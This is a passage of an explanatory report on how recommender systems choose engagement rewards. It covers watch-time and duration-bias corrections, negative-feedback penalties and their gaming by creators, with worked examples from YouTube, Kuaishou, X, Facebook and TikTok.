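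Jeunen and colleagues choose the policy whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound. They cite Goodhart's law as the reason not to choose by the estimate itself. With thousands of candidate policies, the one with the highest estimate probably owes part of its score to luck. Under their rule, a policy estimated at 44%, give or take 1 point, beats one estimated at 46%, give or take 5, because its lower bound is 43% rather than 41%.

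That rule works only if the intervals are wide enough. When a candidate lies far from the weights that most users received, a few users supply nearly all the evidence, and the standard formula understates the uncertainty. The researchers widen the interval according to how many users effectively contribute. In simulations, this cut the sample needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

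Jeunen and colleagues recommend randomising weights with a bell-shaped distribution, which puts more of the draws near the current settings than a uniform distribution does. If a platform draws eight weights uniformly from ranges around their current values, only about one draw in six keeps all of them within the inner 80% of their ranges. Most users then get at least one fairly extreme weight, and the platform learns little about the modest changes it is likely to want.

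Retention was too noisy to learn from directly. The interval for the new weights included a 300% increase, which no change to a recommender could produce. The researchers replaced retention with a learnt reward, a metric fitted to past experiments so that as few users as possible are needed to detect progress towards the company's long-term goal. They then tested the resulting weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms, against weights that staff had already tuned. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

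| | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The policy increased the learnt reward on both platforms. On platform A, however, it had no detectable effect on retention, and the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.07%. Perhaps the real gain was too small to detect, or perhaps the learnt reward and retention diverged once a policy began optimising the reward. Retention results were better on platform B, but the researchers learnt separate weights for each feed there, so the two tests differed in more than the platform. Retention also meant only that someone used the app the next day, which is a short horizon for a long-term goal.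 A platform that wants users to be satisfied next year would need its designers to choose a different reward.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Three weeks of data also can't show how people who post will respond once they notice the new weights. At Facebook, those responses seem to have mattered a great deal.

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. In January 2018 it rebuilt the feed's ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, saying it wanted to favour exchanges between people over passive viewing. The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents about the change and reported in 2021 that a like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30.

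Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was spreading divisive material and so encouraging people to produce it. A leaked document that Milli, Pierson and Garg quote describes research in the European Union, where political parties felt the new ranking had forced them to "skew negative" in their posts and led them towards more extreme policies. Facebook staff found that the high weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

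The parties' complaint is weak evidence on its own. Politicians who campaign negatively have an interest in blaming the algorithm, and nobody knows what they would have posted under the old weights. The evidence on the angry reaction is better because it concerns what appeared in feeds. According to the Washington Post, Facebook cut that reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active.

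A Facebook vice-president of engineering replied to the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company has a team to limit the damage. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why Facebook gave an angry reaction the weight of five likes. "Love" had the same weight as "angry", although "love" is a much better sign that someone is glad to have seen a post.

### Value, noise and gaming

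Milli, Pierson and Garg set out to give designers a principled way of choosing weights. In their model, two creators compete for the top position in one user's feed, and one of their items is worth more to the user on reflection. For each action j, the ranker's prediction for an item is

y_j = v + b_j + ξ_j + e_j

where v is the item's value to the user, b_j is the user's bias towards taking that action on that item whatever its value (as with a headline that people can't resist clicking), ξ_j is random prediction error with variance σ_j², and e_j is the creator's effort to provoke the action.

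An action's value-faithfulness, VF_j, is the average gap between the predictions for the better item and the worse one. The weights that most often put the better item first are

w_j ∝ VF_j / σ_j²

An action should therefore get more weight if it separates good items from bad ones, and less if the ranker predicts it poorly. Suppose saves have a value-faithfulness of 3 and likes have 2, but people save so rarely that the prediction of saves has a variance of 4, compared with 1 for likes. The formula gives likes a weight of 2/1 = 2 and saves a weight of 3/4 = 0.75.

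| Weight on likes | Weight on saves | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 0 | 92% |
| 2 | 3 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 96% |

The weights in the third row depend only on value-faithfulness, and they perform barely better than using likes and ignoring saves. Saves are the more revealing signal, but they help most when their weight is fairly small.

The formula is relevant to X's reason for giving rare actions large weights. Suppose the better of two posts gets 50% more likes and 50% more copied links than the worse one. If likes are 40 times as common as copied links, the gap between the posts is 40 times larger for likes. But the variance of an estimate made by counting actions over the same number of views is also about 40 times larger for likes, so the formula gives both actions about the same weight. On this reasoning, rarity alone doesn't justify a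 large weight. Copied links would have to be better evidence of value than likes, or X would have to want them for another reason, such as bringing in visitors. However, a neural network that learns from many posts at once may make errors that don't follow this pattern, so those errors would need to be measured before this argument could be used to judge X's weights.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry), assumed that a "love" was worth 1 to the user, and valued each of the others by its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they ranked the most-viewed links using weights estimated from the month before. They compared three sets of weights: their own, a set based on value-faithfulness alone, and Facebook's rule of 5 for every emoji reaction and 1 for a like. Their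 own weights produced the most value by this measure. The top links under those weights also included less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, although the calculation hadn't considered either factor.

The result on value is partly circular, because the same "love" reactions define value and help set the weights. The improvements on misinformation and site quality are more persuasive, because they were measured by fact-checkers' verdicts and experts' ratings. However, the study only re-ranked old links, used the same ranking for every user, and left comments and shares out of the score. It also can't show how publishers would have reacted.

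In the model, each creator weighs the chance of coming first against the effort it takes. At equilibrium, the effort they put into an action is proportional to its weight divided by how hard it is to provoke. If replies and likes were equally hard to provoke, creators facing X's August weights would put ten times as much effort into replies as into likes. Each action is as hard for one creator to provoke as for the other, so both make the same effort, and the better item comes first as often as it would if neither had tried. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easily creators can game an action. Creators do better when the weight is on actions that are hard to fake, because they waste less effort keeping up with each other. They also waste little effort when predictions are very noisy, because the ranking is then nearly random, and when predictions are very accurate,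 because a little extra effort won't change the order.

Real creators differ in skill and scruples, so their efforts to game the ranking don't cancel out. Suppose post A in the earlier example began with a reply probability of 0.01 and a score of 0.064, less than half of post B's 0.131. If its author adds "agree or disagree?" to the end and the reply probability rises to 0.03, A overtakes B without being any better. Gaming can also harm users by making the items themselves worse, as a misleading headline does, but the model leaves this out because it holds each item's value fixed. A designer who thinks either problem is common has good reason to put less weight on replies than the formula suggests, or to discount the replies that creators solicit, as X has begun to do with labels for bait.

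## Rewarding watch time and completion

Watch time is the densest engagement signal a video platform has, because the player records how long every viewer watches, while most viewers neither like the video nor comment on it. YouTube made watch time its leading signal for recommendations in 2012, after previously rewarding clicks. In 2025, the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou built a reward for a new recommender mainly from watch time.

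### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same page of top videos, as its engineer Cristos Goodrow recalled in a 2021 post for YouTube. By early 2011, when Goodrow took over search and recommendations, the team was using machine learning to maximise clicks, and view counts rose sharply. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives the example of viewers looking for footage of a recent fight. They would click on a video with a thumbnail of a punch and a title about a knockout, find a man in a living room talking about the fight, and go back to try another.

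Viewers click before they have seen any of the video, so rewarding clicks means rewarding thumbnails and titles. It also counts failed attempts to find a video as successes. A viewer who watched the openings of three fakes before finding the real footage added four views to the total, three more than a viewer who found it at once.

On 12 March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become the leading signal, though clicks would still count. The post compared the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. The change took effect on 15 March, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day. According to Business Insider, the number of visitors held steady, and by May the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched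 Over Views* reported that YouTube made the same change to its search results later that year. One creator, who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, phoned Goodrow to complain about having to go back to work.

The longer watch times don't prove that viewers were better off, because the new system selected for watch time. The steady number of visitors is slightly better evidence, since annoyed viewers could have left.

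Creators adapted within months, and in August 2012 YouTube reported that some were shortening their videos to raise the percentage watched, while others were lengthening them to collect more minutes. It warned that both tactics could backfire, because the system optimised the whole viewing session. Under that measure, a three-minute video that leads to 20 more minutes of viewing scores higher than a ten-minute video after which the viewer leaves. Goodrow likewise told WNYC Studios that the time people spent mattered, not just the percentage of a video they watched.

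Rewarding watch time also gives creators a reason to delay the payoff, though YouTube doesn't mention this in its posts. A baking video that promises a spectacular cake and shows it only in the last ten seconds will probably keep people watching longer than one that opens with the cake, even if the second video is more useful to anyone who wants to bake it.

In 2021 Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. By then YouTube had added a measure it calls valued watchtime, which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate highly in surveys or are predicted to rate highly.

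YouTube still shows the public a view count, and views have become easier to accumulate. Since 31 March 2025, according to YouTube, every start or replay of a Short has counted as a view, with no minimum watch time, so a clip that plays three times for one viewer counts as three views. On 24 August 2026, YouTube extended counting from the first frame to all formats, but it did not change its recommendations and continued to base payments on the stricter "engaged view" (YouTube, 2026). A creator who inflates the public count may impress a sponsor, but the count itself doesn't increase reach or advertising income.

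### Duration bias

Duration bias is the distortion that results when a recommender treats watch time as a sign of interest, even though a video's length also affects how long people watch it. Suppose a user watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 40 seconds of a two-minute video. The two-minute video has the higher watch time, but the clip has the higher completion rate, the share of a video's length that the user played, at 90% against 33%.

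Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, found that on WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service, average watch time rose with a video's length while the average share watched fell. Dividing watch time by length therefore reverses duration bias instead of removing it, and a platform that rewards completion gives creators a reason to cut a two-minute video into twelve clips. Loops make this worse if the platform counts replayed seconds, because a 10-second clip that plays three times has a completion rate of 300%. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, found that replays are more common on short videos. They interpreted replays as a sign of strong interest, which is often right, but a creator can also get replays by hiding the join between a clip's end and its beginning.

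Zheng and colleagues show how much video length alone can contribute to a watch-time score. They compared seven standard models that predict watch time with two crude rules, one that put the longest videos first and one that shuffled them.

| | Total watch time of the top videos | Plays under two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 117.4 | 3,850 |
| Longest first | 202.9 | 3,679 |
| Best trained model on watch time | 206.1 | 3,550 |

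The trained model beat the longest-first rule by less than 2%, and it chose almost as many videos that people abandoned immediately as the rule did. In a later comparison of two models, 60-second videos, the longest in the data, made up more than half of each model's recommendations, while videos under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%. Zheng and colleagues point out that short-video apps place advertisements between videos, so unlike YouTube, they don't earn more from longer videos.

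One cause is how engineers train such models. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard method that YouTube's engineers published in 2016. The model learns to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, and each click is weighted by the number of seconds the person then watched. If 1,000 people see a thumbnail and 20 of them click and watch for 100 seconds each, the weighted odds of a click are 2,000/980, or about 2.04, which is close to the true average of 2 seconds per person. Because of this weighting, long plays, which come mostly from long videos, dominate the training.

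The recommendations then produce the next round of training data. Over 11 months, Kuaishou showed long videos more and more often. Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked there, attribute this to the goal of maximising watch time, but counts of what users saw can't rule out that creators were uploading longer videos anyway.

### Comparing videos of similar length

The simplest correction is to compare each play with other plays of similarly long videos. The example below does this for the same two plays, using invented figures for the behavior of all users.

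| | 10-second clip | Two-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds this user watched | 9 | 40 |
| Average for videos of this length | 7 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 25 |
| Share of plays no longer than this one | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Zhan and colleagues use the last row. Their method, D2Q, sorts past plays by the length of the video and splits them into equal groups. For each play of w seconds in group k, it computes Φₖ(w), the share of plays in that group that lasted w seconds or less. A single model h then learns to predict this share from the user u and the video v, by minimising

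Σ (h(u, v) − Φₖ(w))²

To predict seconds for a new video, D2Q reverses the last step:

predicted watch time = Φₖ⁻¹(h(u, v))

If the model predicts 0.65 for the clip and 0.75 for the longer video, the predictions convert back to 9 and 40 seconds. Kuaishou then ranks by those seconds, so the longer video still ranks higher. Zhan and colleagues intend this. They argue that people do spend more time on longer videos, which a prediction should reflect, but that platforms also show longer videos more often, which distorts the training. D2Q aims to remove only the distortion. It predicts watch time better, but leaves open whether a platform should rank by predicted watch time.

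In a 24-hour live test with about 15 million users in each group, a version of D2Q raised total watch time by 0.746% over a model that predicted seconds directly. Zhan and colleagues say a change of algorithm usually raises watch time by around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change detectably. The result is good evidence that the predictions improved, but it doesn't show whether users valued the extra time.

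Zheng and colleagues change the target itself. Their watch-time gain is

gain = (w − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of watch time for videos of the same length, to the nearest second or so. The clip scores (9 − 7)/2.5 = 0.8 and the longer video scores (40 − 30)/25 = 0.4, so this time the clip wins. The two methods disagree even before D2Q converts its shares back into seconds, because a few people watch two-minute videos to the end, and those plays inflate the standard deviation by which the gain divides.

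Their full system, DVR, ranks videos by predicted gain. They remove video length from the model's inputs, but the model could still infer it from clues such as category, so they add a second network that tries to predict length from the predicted gain and train the main model to make that prediction fail. With gain as the target, 60-second videos fell from over half of the recommendations to about 19%, and videos under 20 seconds rose to about 9%. Most of the other reported improvements are in gain itself, which DVR trains on. Plays under two seconds are a fairer test, and for one standard model the full system cut them by 7% on WeChat's data and 10% on Kuaishou's. Zheng and colleagues ran all of these tests on old logs and left live tests for later.

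The maximum watch-time gain also depends on a video's length. Finishing the 10-second clip gives a gain of (10 − 7)/2.5 = 1.2, while finishing the two-minute video gives (120 − 30)/25 = 3.6. With these figures, even a clip that every user finishes cannot reach the longer video's maximum. Percentiles avoid this problem because their maximum is 1 for every length.

A model that handles video length well still makes errors that depend on watch time. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DADF*, grouped Kuaishou's predictions by actual watch time and found them too high for short plays and too low for long ones, for both short and long videos. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model without enough information to identify which viewers will leave has to predict something in between. They could predict the rest of the error, and corrected it by multiplying each prediction by a learned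 factor. In the main ranking stage, this correction raised average time spent per device by 0.649%, and Kuaishou now uses it for all its traffic.

### When the video ends too soon

A percentile treats everyone who finishes a video as equally and maximally interested. Data from Kuaishou and WeChat casts doubt on this. Zhao and colleagues found that, among completed plays, viewers liked or forwarded longer videos more often than short ones. Finishing a clip of a few seconds takes little interest, so someone who loved it and someone who just didn't bother to swipe have the same recorded watch time.

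Zhao and colleagues therefore try to estimate counterfactual watch time, the time a user would have spent if the video had been long enough. In their model

observed time = min(wanted time, length)

If a user leaves a video early, the time they wanted to watch is the time they watched. If they reach the end, the platform learns only that they wanted to watch for at least the length of the video. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a survival study.

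To turn seconds into interest, they treat watching as a purchase. Each further second brings less enjoyment than the one before and costs the same amount of time and attention, c. With total enjoyment of a·log(w + 1), where a grows with the user's interest, one more second is worth a/(w + 1). A rational user stops when that equals c, at

w = a/c − 1

Zhao and colleagues set a = −1/log r, where r is interest on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving for r gives

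r = exp(−1 / (c(w + 1)))

With c = 0.1, the user's 9 seconds imply an interest of 0.37, and the 40 seconds imply 0.78. If the user had finished the clip, the formula would give only a lower limit of 0.40. For an unfinished video, training adjusts the model so that its predictions make the observed interest likely. For a finished one, training makes an interest at or above the limit likely, and other information about the user and the video determines how far above the limit it is.

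The counterfactual method helps most where many people finish what they watch. In the WeChat data, viewers finished 45.5% of videos. With one type of prediction model, ranking by watch-time gain scored 0.602, ranking by raw predicted seconds scored 0.639, and the counterfactual method scored 0.703, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But with a different type of model, ranking by gain also scored 0.703, only 0.004 below the counterfactual method. The test is also partly circular, because its definition of interest comes from Zhao and colleagues' own theory. Nobody can observe real interest, so they counted users as interested if they watched past a fixed number of seconds or finished a video shorter than that.

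The theory also assumes that the time people want to spend on a video doesn't depend on its length. In the example, this means that a user who leaves a 10-second clip after 9 seconds wanted to watch for exactly 9. A more natural explanation is that the joke was over. A good joke may need only ten seconds, so wanting to watch for a short time isn't always a sign of low interest.

### Comparing users with themselves

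How much of a video someone watches depends on their patience as well as the video's length. For a user who finishes nearly every short clip, watching 9 seconds of a 10-second clip is a mediocre result, regardless of how much the average user watches.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, make two comparisons for every play. Q_video is the share of the video's viewers who watched for no longer than this user did. Q_user is the share of the user's own plays, among videos in the same range of lengths, that lasted no longer than this one. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, they combine the two as

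Q = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(Q_user) + Φ⁻¹(Q_video)) / √2 )

If 40 seconds is longer than 75% of the user's own plays and 90% of other viewers' plays of the video, the combined score is 0.92. This score is higher than either figure because the formula counts the two comparisons as separate evidence for the same conclusion.

Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tested the combined score on a large short-video platform. Watch time rose by 0.32%, finished plays rose by 1.11% and skips fell by 0.86%. The number of days people used the app rose by only 0.03%, and the researchers give no margins of error.

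The paper proves that Q_video, which compares a user's watch time with other viewers', averages one half for every video. This removes the effects of length and popularity, which the paper counts as a strength, but it also removes the effect of quality. If most viewers abandon a dull video after three seconds, a user who lasts five seconds gets a high score for it. Q_user restores some of that information, because five seconds will rank low among the user's own plays of similar videos.

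### Kuaishou's OneRec-V2

OneRec-V2 is a recommender that generates the identifiers of the videos to show, much as a chatbot generates words. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's OneRec team, describes a reward that compares each play only with the same user's past plays. A video of d seconds goes into bucket number

⌊log_β d⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down and β sets how wide the buckets are. With β = 2, one bucket holds videos of 8 to just under 16 seconds and another holds those of 64 to just under 128. The score is then

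q = (past plays in the bucket that lasted no longer than this one) / (all past plays in the bucket)

Suppose the user's past plays lasted 8, 9, 10 and 10 seconds in the first bucket and 5, 10, 20 and 60 seconds in the second. The clip's 9 seconds matches or exceeds two of the four plays in the first bucket, so the clip scores 0.50. The longer video's 40 seconds exceeds three of the four in the second, so it scores 0.75. The longer video ranks higher, as it did on raw time, but now because 40 seconds is long compared with this user's past plays in the same bucket.

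In each batch of training data, plays in the top quarter by q get a reward of +1, plays that drew an explicit complaint such as a dislike get −1, and all others get 0. If the cut-off in a batch is 0.70, the longer video gets +1 and the clip gets 0.

The OneRec team used this reward to train two versions on about the same number of plays. One learned only from plays of videos that Kuaishou's older recommendation pipeline had chosen. The other also learned from plays of videos that OneRec had chosen, including the test version's own picks. The table shows changes on Kuaishou's main app compared with the previous OneRec.

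| | Older pipeline's samples only | With OneRec's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Video views | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

The first version increased watch time but reduced views and comments. Dividing the change in watch time by the change in views shows that the average play became about 2% longer, so people watched fewer videos but spent longer on each. That isn't necessarily bad, since one absorbing video may be worth more than two forgettable ones. But the reward included neither views nor comments, so it didn't limit how far either could fall. In the second version, the average play was almost as long as before, and people watched more videos.

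The first version gained more watch time, so a team that judged the test by watch time alone would have chosen it. The second version did better on everything else in the table, including time in the app, which the OneRec team treats as its most important measure. Whether those improvements justify the smaller gain in watch time depends on what Kuaishou wants.

The test also shows that a trade-off between two metrics may not come from the reward, since both versions had the same one. The OneRec team's explanation is that a model improves by learning from reactions to its own choices. The comparison supports this, though it doesn't reveal what it was about those samples that brought the comments back. The report gives no confidence intervals, but watch time, views and comments moved in the same directions on Kuaishou Lite, a second app, where comments went from −4.860% to +5.067%. (In a separate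 comparison, a learned reward model raised comments more and time in the app less.)

Kuaishou then tested a larger version for a week, again with rewards from user feedback. Time in the main app rose by 0.467%, and a measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.069%. However, when the company sent all requests from a separate test group to OneRec-V2, views of videos without an established audience fell by 44.7%. That drop reflects the whole system, not just the reward, but a reward based on one viewer's watch time does leave out the benefit of giving a new creator a chance.

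### Loopholes that remain

The published tests don't check for exploits of these corrected rewards, but one can infer several from the formulas. The clearest is that the longest videos in each bucket have an advantage. For example, a user's past plays in the 64-to-128-second bucket might have lasted 20, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. If this user tends to watch half of each video, a 66-second video gets 33 seconds of watch time and a score of 0.50, while a 126-second video gets 63 seconds and a score of 1. A creator would therefore benefit from stretching a 66-second video to 126 seconds, as long as viewers still watched half. At 128 seconds, though, the video would move into the next bucket and be the shortest there.

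Creators may never learn where the boundaries are, but the recommender could still learn to favour videos just below them because those videos earn more reward. Such learning would be reward hacking in the strict sense. Narrower groups would shrink the advantage but leave fewer plays in each for comparison. Zhan and colleagues' predictions got slightly worse when they went from 30 groups to 100, even with 1.2 billion plays to train on, and a single user's history is far smaller. A platform could instead compare each play with the user's plays of the videos nearest to it in length, which would at least remove the boundaries.

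Short clips still have an advantage because OneRec-V2's formula counts ties in a play's favour. In the example, one more second would have raised the clip's score from 0.50 to 1. If a user finishes most 10-second clips, each one they finish will score near 1, even if it is forgettable. A two-minute video scores 1 only if the user watches it for at least as long as their longest play of that length. If many users behave like this, routine completions could fill much of the top quarter.

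The reward also depends on how a play compares with the user's other recent plays. Suppose the feed deteriorates until the user's plays of two-minute videos last 2, 4, 5 and 8 seconds. A play of 9 seconds then scores 1, although a month earlier it would have scored 0.25. Since a quarter of each batch earns +1 however bad the batch is, the reward can't fall when the whole feed gets worse. Kuaishou would have to detect the decline with another measure, such as time in the app or return visits.

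None of the corrections removes the incentive to delay the payoff. The baking video that shows the cake only at the end is compared with other videos of the same length, and it will beat them if people wait. The corrections also don't separate the impulsive viewing that Kleinberg and colleagues describe from viewing that people are glad of afterwards. In OneRec-V2's reward, a long play can count against a video only if the viewer explicitly complains, so a viewer who regrets those two minutes but presses nothing may still earn the video a +1.

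## Penalising negative feedback

Watch time alone doesn't show whether users regret what they watched, so recommenders also use negative feedback, meaning any sign that a user did not want an item. Explicit negative feedback is a deliberate objection, such as pressing "dislike" or "not interested", muting or blocking an account, or reporting a post. Implicit negative feedback is behaviour that suggests a lack of interest, mainly a quick skip.

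### Rare complaints and ambiguous skips

Skips are plentiful because users have to skip videos to move through a short-video feed. According to *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback* (2023), which describes Kuaishou's system, a skip is often the only response the app collects about a video. But Chang and colleagues point out that a short watch can mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. For example, someone who swipes past a weather forecast after three seconds may already have learnt what they wanted to know.

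Complaints are clearer but scarce, partly because the buttons for making them are hard to find. TikTok users have to long-press a video or open its share menu to reach "Not interested". In a survey of 300 American adults for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 44% didn't know that YouTube had such a button, though most of those who knew about it had used it.

Viewers who give no negative feedback may still dislike a video. Suppose 100 of 1,000 viewers hate a video, but only two of them give negative feedback. A model that treats the other 998 as satisfied learns from 98 wrong examples. Even explicit feedback can be hard to interpret, since someone who rejects a cooking video may object to the presenter, the recipe or seeing a tenth cooking video that evening. Removing all cooking videos would be right only in the last case, and perhaps only for that evening.

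Platforms use this evidence in four main ways. They give predicted complaints a negative action weight, train models on complaints as examples of what not to recommend, filter items out altogether, or survey people about bad experiences and predict the answers.

### X's negative weights

X's published code contains these penalties.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
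| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |

X raised the penalty for "not interested" in steps, to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November, a total rise of 29%. But X raised the weight on likes by a larger percentage, so the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like.

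In the earlier example, post A draws replies and post B draws likes. If the user is 0.1 percentage points more likely to mark A "not interested", then with the December weights A's score falls by 0.001 × 55.72, or about 0.056, which puts it below B's.

| | August weights | December weights |
|---|---|---|
| Post A before the penalty | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Post A after the penalty | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| Post B | 0.100 | 0.131 |

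A would have stayed ahead with the August weights. The change in the weight on likes did more to reverse the order than the change in the penalty. With December's penalty and August's weight on likes, A would still have led by 0.104 to 0.100.

X multiplies its penalties, like its other weights, by one viewer's predicted probabilities. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. If the model predicts a 5% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 0.001% chance that they will report it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the post's score under the August weights, and the predicted report subtracts 0.0023.

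X also limits how far a score can fall. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that when the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero. The post then ranks below every post with a positive total, but posts with negative totals keep their order relative to each other.

### Training a model on complaints

A negative weight acts only on posts that reach the ranker. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, worked on the model that finds candidates for it. Their platform was a Google short-form service with billions of users. Such models usually learn only from items that people liked or watched. For a positive example, training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to recommending the item, so it pushes p up. For an item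 that the user disliked or skipped, Wang and colleagues add a "not-to-recommend" loss,

−log(1 − p)

which pushes p down. A designer might instead try giving the ordinary loss a negative weight, so that training minimises log p. This has no lower limit. Cutting p from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the loss by a further 6.9, although no user would notice, and the updates to the model can blow up as p approaches zero. With the not-to-recommend loss, both probabilities give a loss of almost exactly zero, and training can move on to items that the model might really recommend.

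Results in the live tests depended heavily on how a model used dislikes. The numbers below are changes in the dislike rate on the service's homepage, compared with a model that ignored dislikes.

| Use of dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| As information about the user's history only | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Removing disliked items from that history | −0.84% |
| As history and as training labels | −2.44% |

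After Wang and colleagues added dislikes to the training labels, repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. A model trained on dislikes should reduce them, so the 2.05% fall in the number of people dismissing items is better evidence, because dismissals weren't added to the training. Total viewers fell by only 0.14%. In the service's full-screen feed, satisfied viewing, as predicted by a model trained on surveys, didn't change, while unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%.

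A separate test used skips as negative labels. Overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%, and the number of people using the service for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. Under the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, that last increase is good only if those people are glad they spent the time.

Falling dislike rates don't show how the system responds to a single user's dislike, so the researchers also ran 2,000 simulations. Each simulated user went through a series of items, watched the fiftieth for a long time, and then either disliked it or didn't. When dislikes appeared only in the user's history, the dislike cut the share of next recommendations from the same content group by 22.7%. When dislikes were also used as training labels, the cut was 60.8%. Both figures cover only the next set of candidates, before any ranking.

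Engineers often train a music recommender by contrasting songs that people played with songs drawn at random, many of which those people might have enjoyed. At the radio company SiriusXM, *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) instead used songs that listeners had rejected, which improved test accuracy by about 6% and cut training time by about 60%.

### Filtering items out

A negative action weight only lowers a post's score, so enough predicted likes can outweigh it, while a filter removes the post whatever its score. A filter is therefore the right tool for an explicit instruction such as a block, but it is risky when the system only predicts that the user would dislike the post.

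X filters posts in a visibility system separate from the ranker. This system can show a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. X designs some of its spam classifiers to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch innocent posts. It accepts more of these errors when recommending strangers' posts than when showing people posts from accounts they follow. X skips 26 of the checks for an author's followers, so a post can reach them but be dropped for everyone else.

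### Asking people about bad experiences

TikTok puts surveys in the feed, where they reach people who would never look for a feedback button. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. One asks whether the user liked a recent video. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then picks a reason, such as sexual, hateful, violent or uninteresting content. A dislike doesn't give that reason. A model predicts the probability of each answer for every video, and each prediction enters the ranking score with its own weight.

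Yu and colleagues correct for people who don't answer by training a second model to predict how likely each user is to answer, then weighting each answer by the inverse of that probability. Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 1,000 keen users, of whom 4% answer, and 1,000 reluctant ones, of whom 1% answer. If 10% of the keen users and 30% of the reluctant ones find the video inappropriate, TikTok receives 50 answers, of which 7, or 14%, are complaints. Counting each keen user's answer 25 times and each reluctant user's answer 100 times gives 400 complaints out of 2,000, which is the true rate of 20%.

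The correction raised the model's score for predicting satisfaction answers from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to respond, where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers could check this only on people who did answer. If two users look identical to the model and the offended one is less likely to reply, the weights can't correct for the missing complaint. Some people also answer at random, a problem Yu and colleagues leave for later work.

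After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. With a later version, described in *Unified Survey Modeling to Limit Negative User Experiences*, reports fell by 2.51%, dislikes by 2.59% and "inappropriate" answers by 4.08%, while likes rose by 0.67%, according to the paper's RecSys 2025 poster abstract. The rise in likes matters because a platform could easily cut complaints by showing people less of everything they react to. The effect on return visits seems tiny. Yu and colleagues measured it for one improvement to the model's design, which raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

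Raju, Sharma and colleagues argue in a TikTok case study from the same conference that small, well-designed feedback tools can improve the feed and long-term engagement. Two of the five authors also worked on the survey models, so the study isn't independent confirmation. Malani, Zhang and Liu, who also presented there, used a large language model that can process video to make up for the shortage of answers by generating extra labels for training a ranking model. They report more engagement and fewer bad experiences in surveys, though a ranker trained this way also learns the language model's mistakes.

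### Do the buttons work?

The best-known test of YouTube's feedback buttons is *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022 by Ricks and McCrosky of Mozilla and based on more than 22,000 volunteers who installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one kind of feedback, or none if the volunteer was in the control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube replied that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work, and that the controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers.

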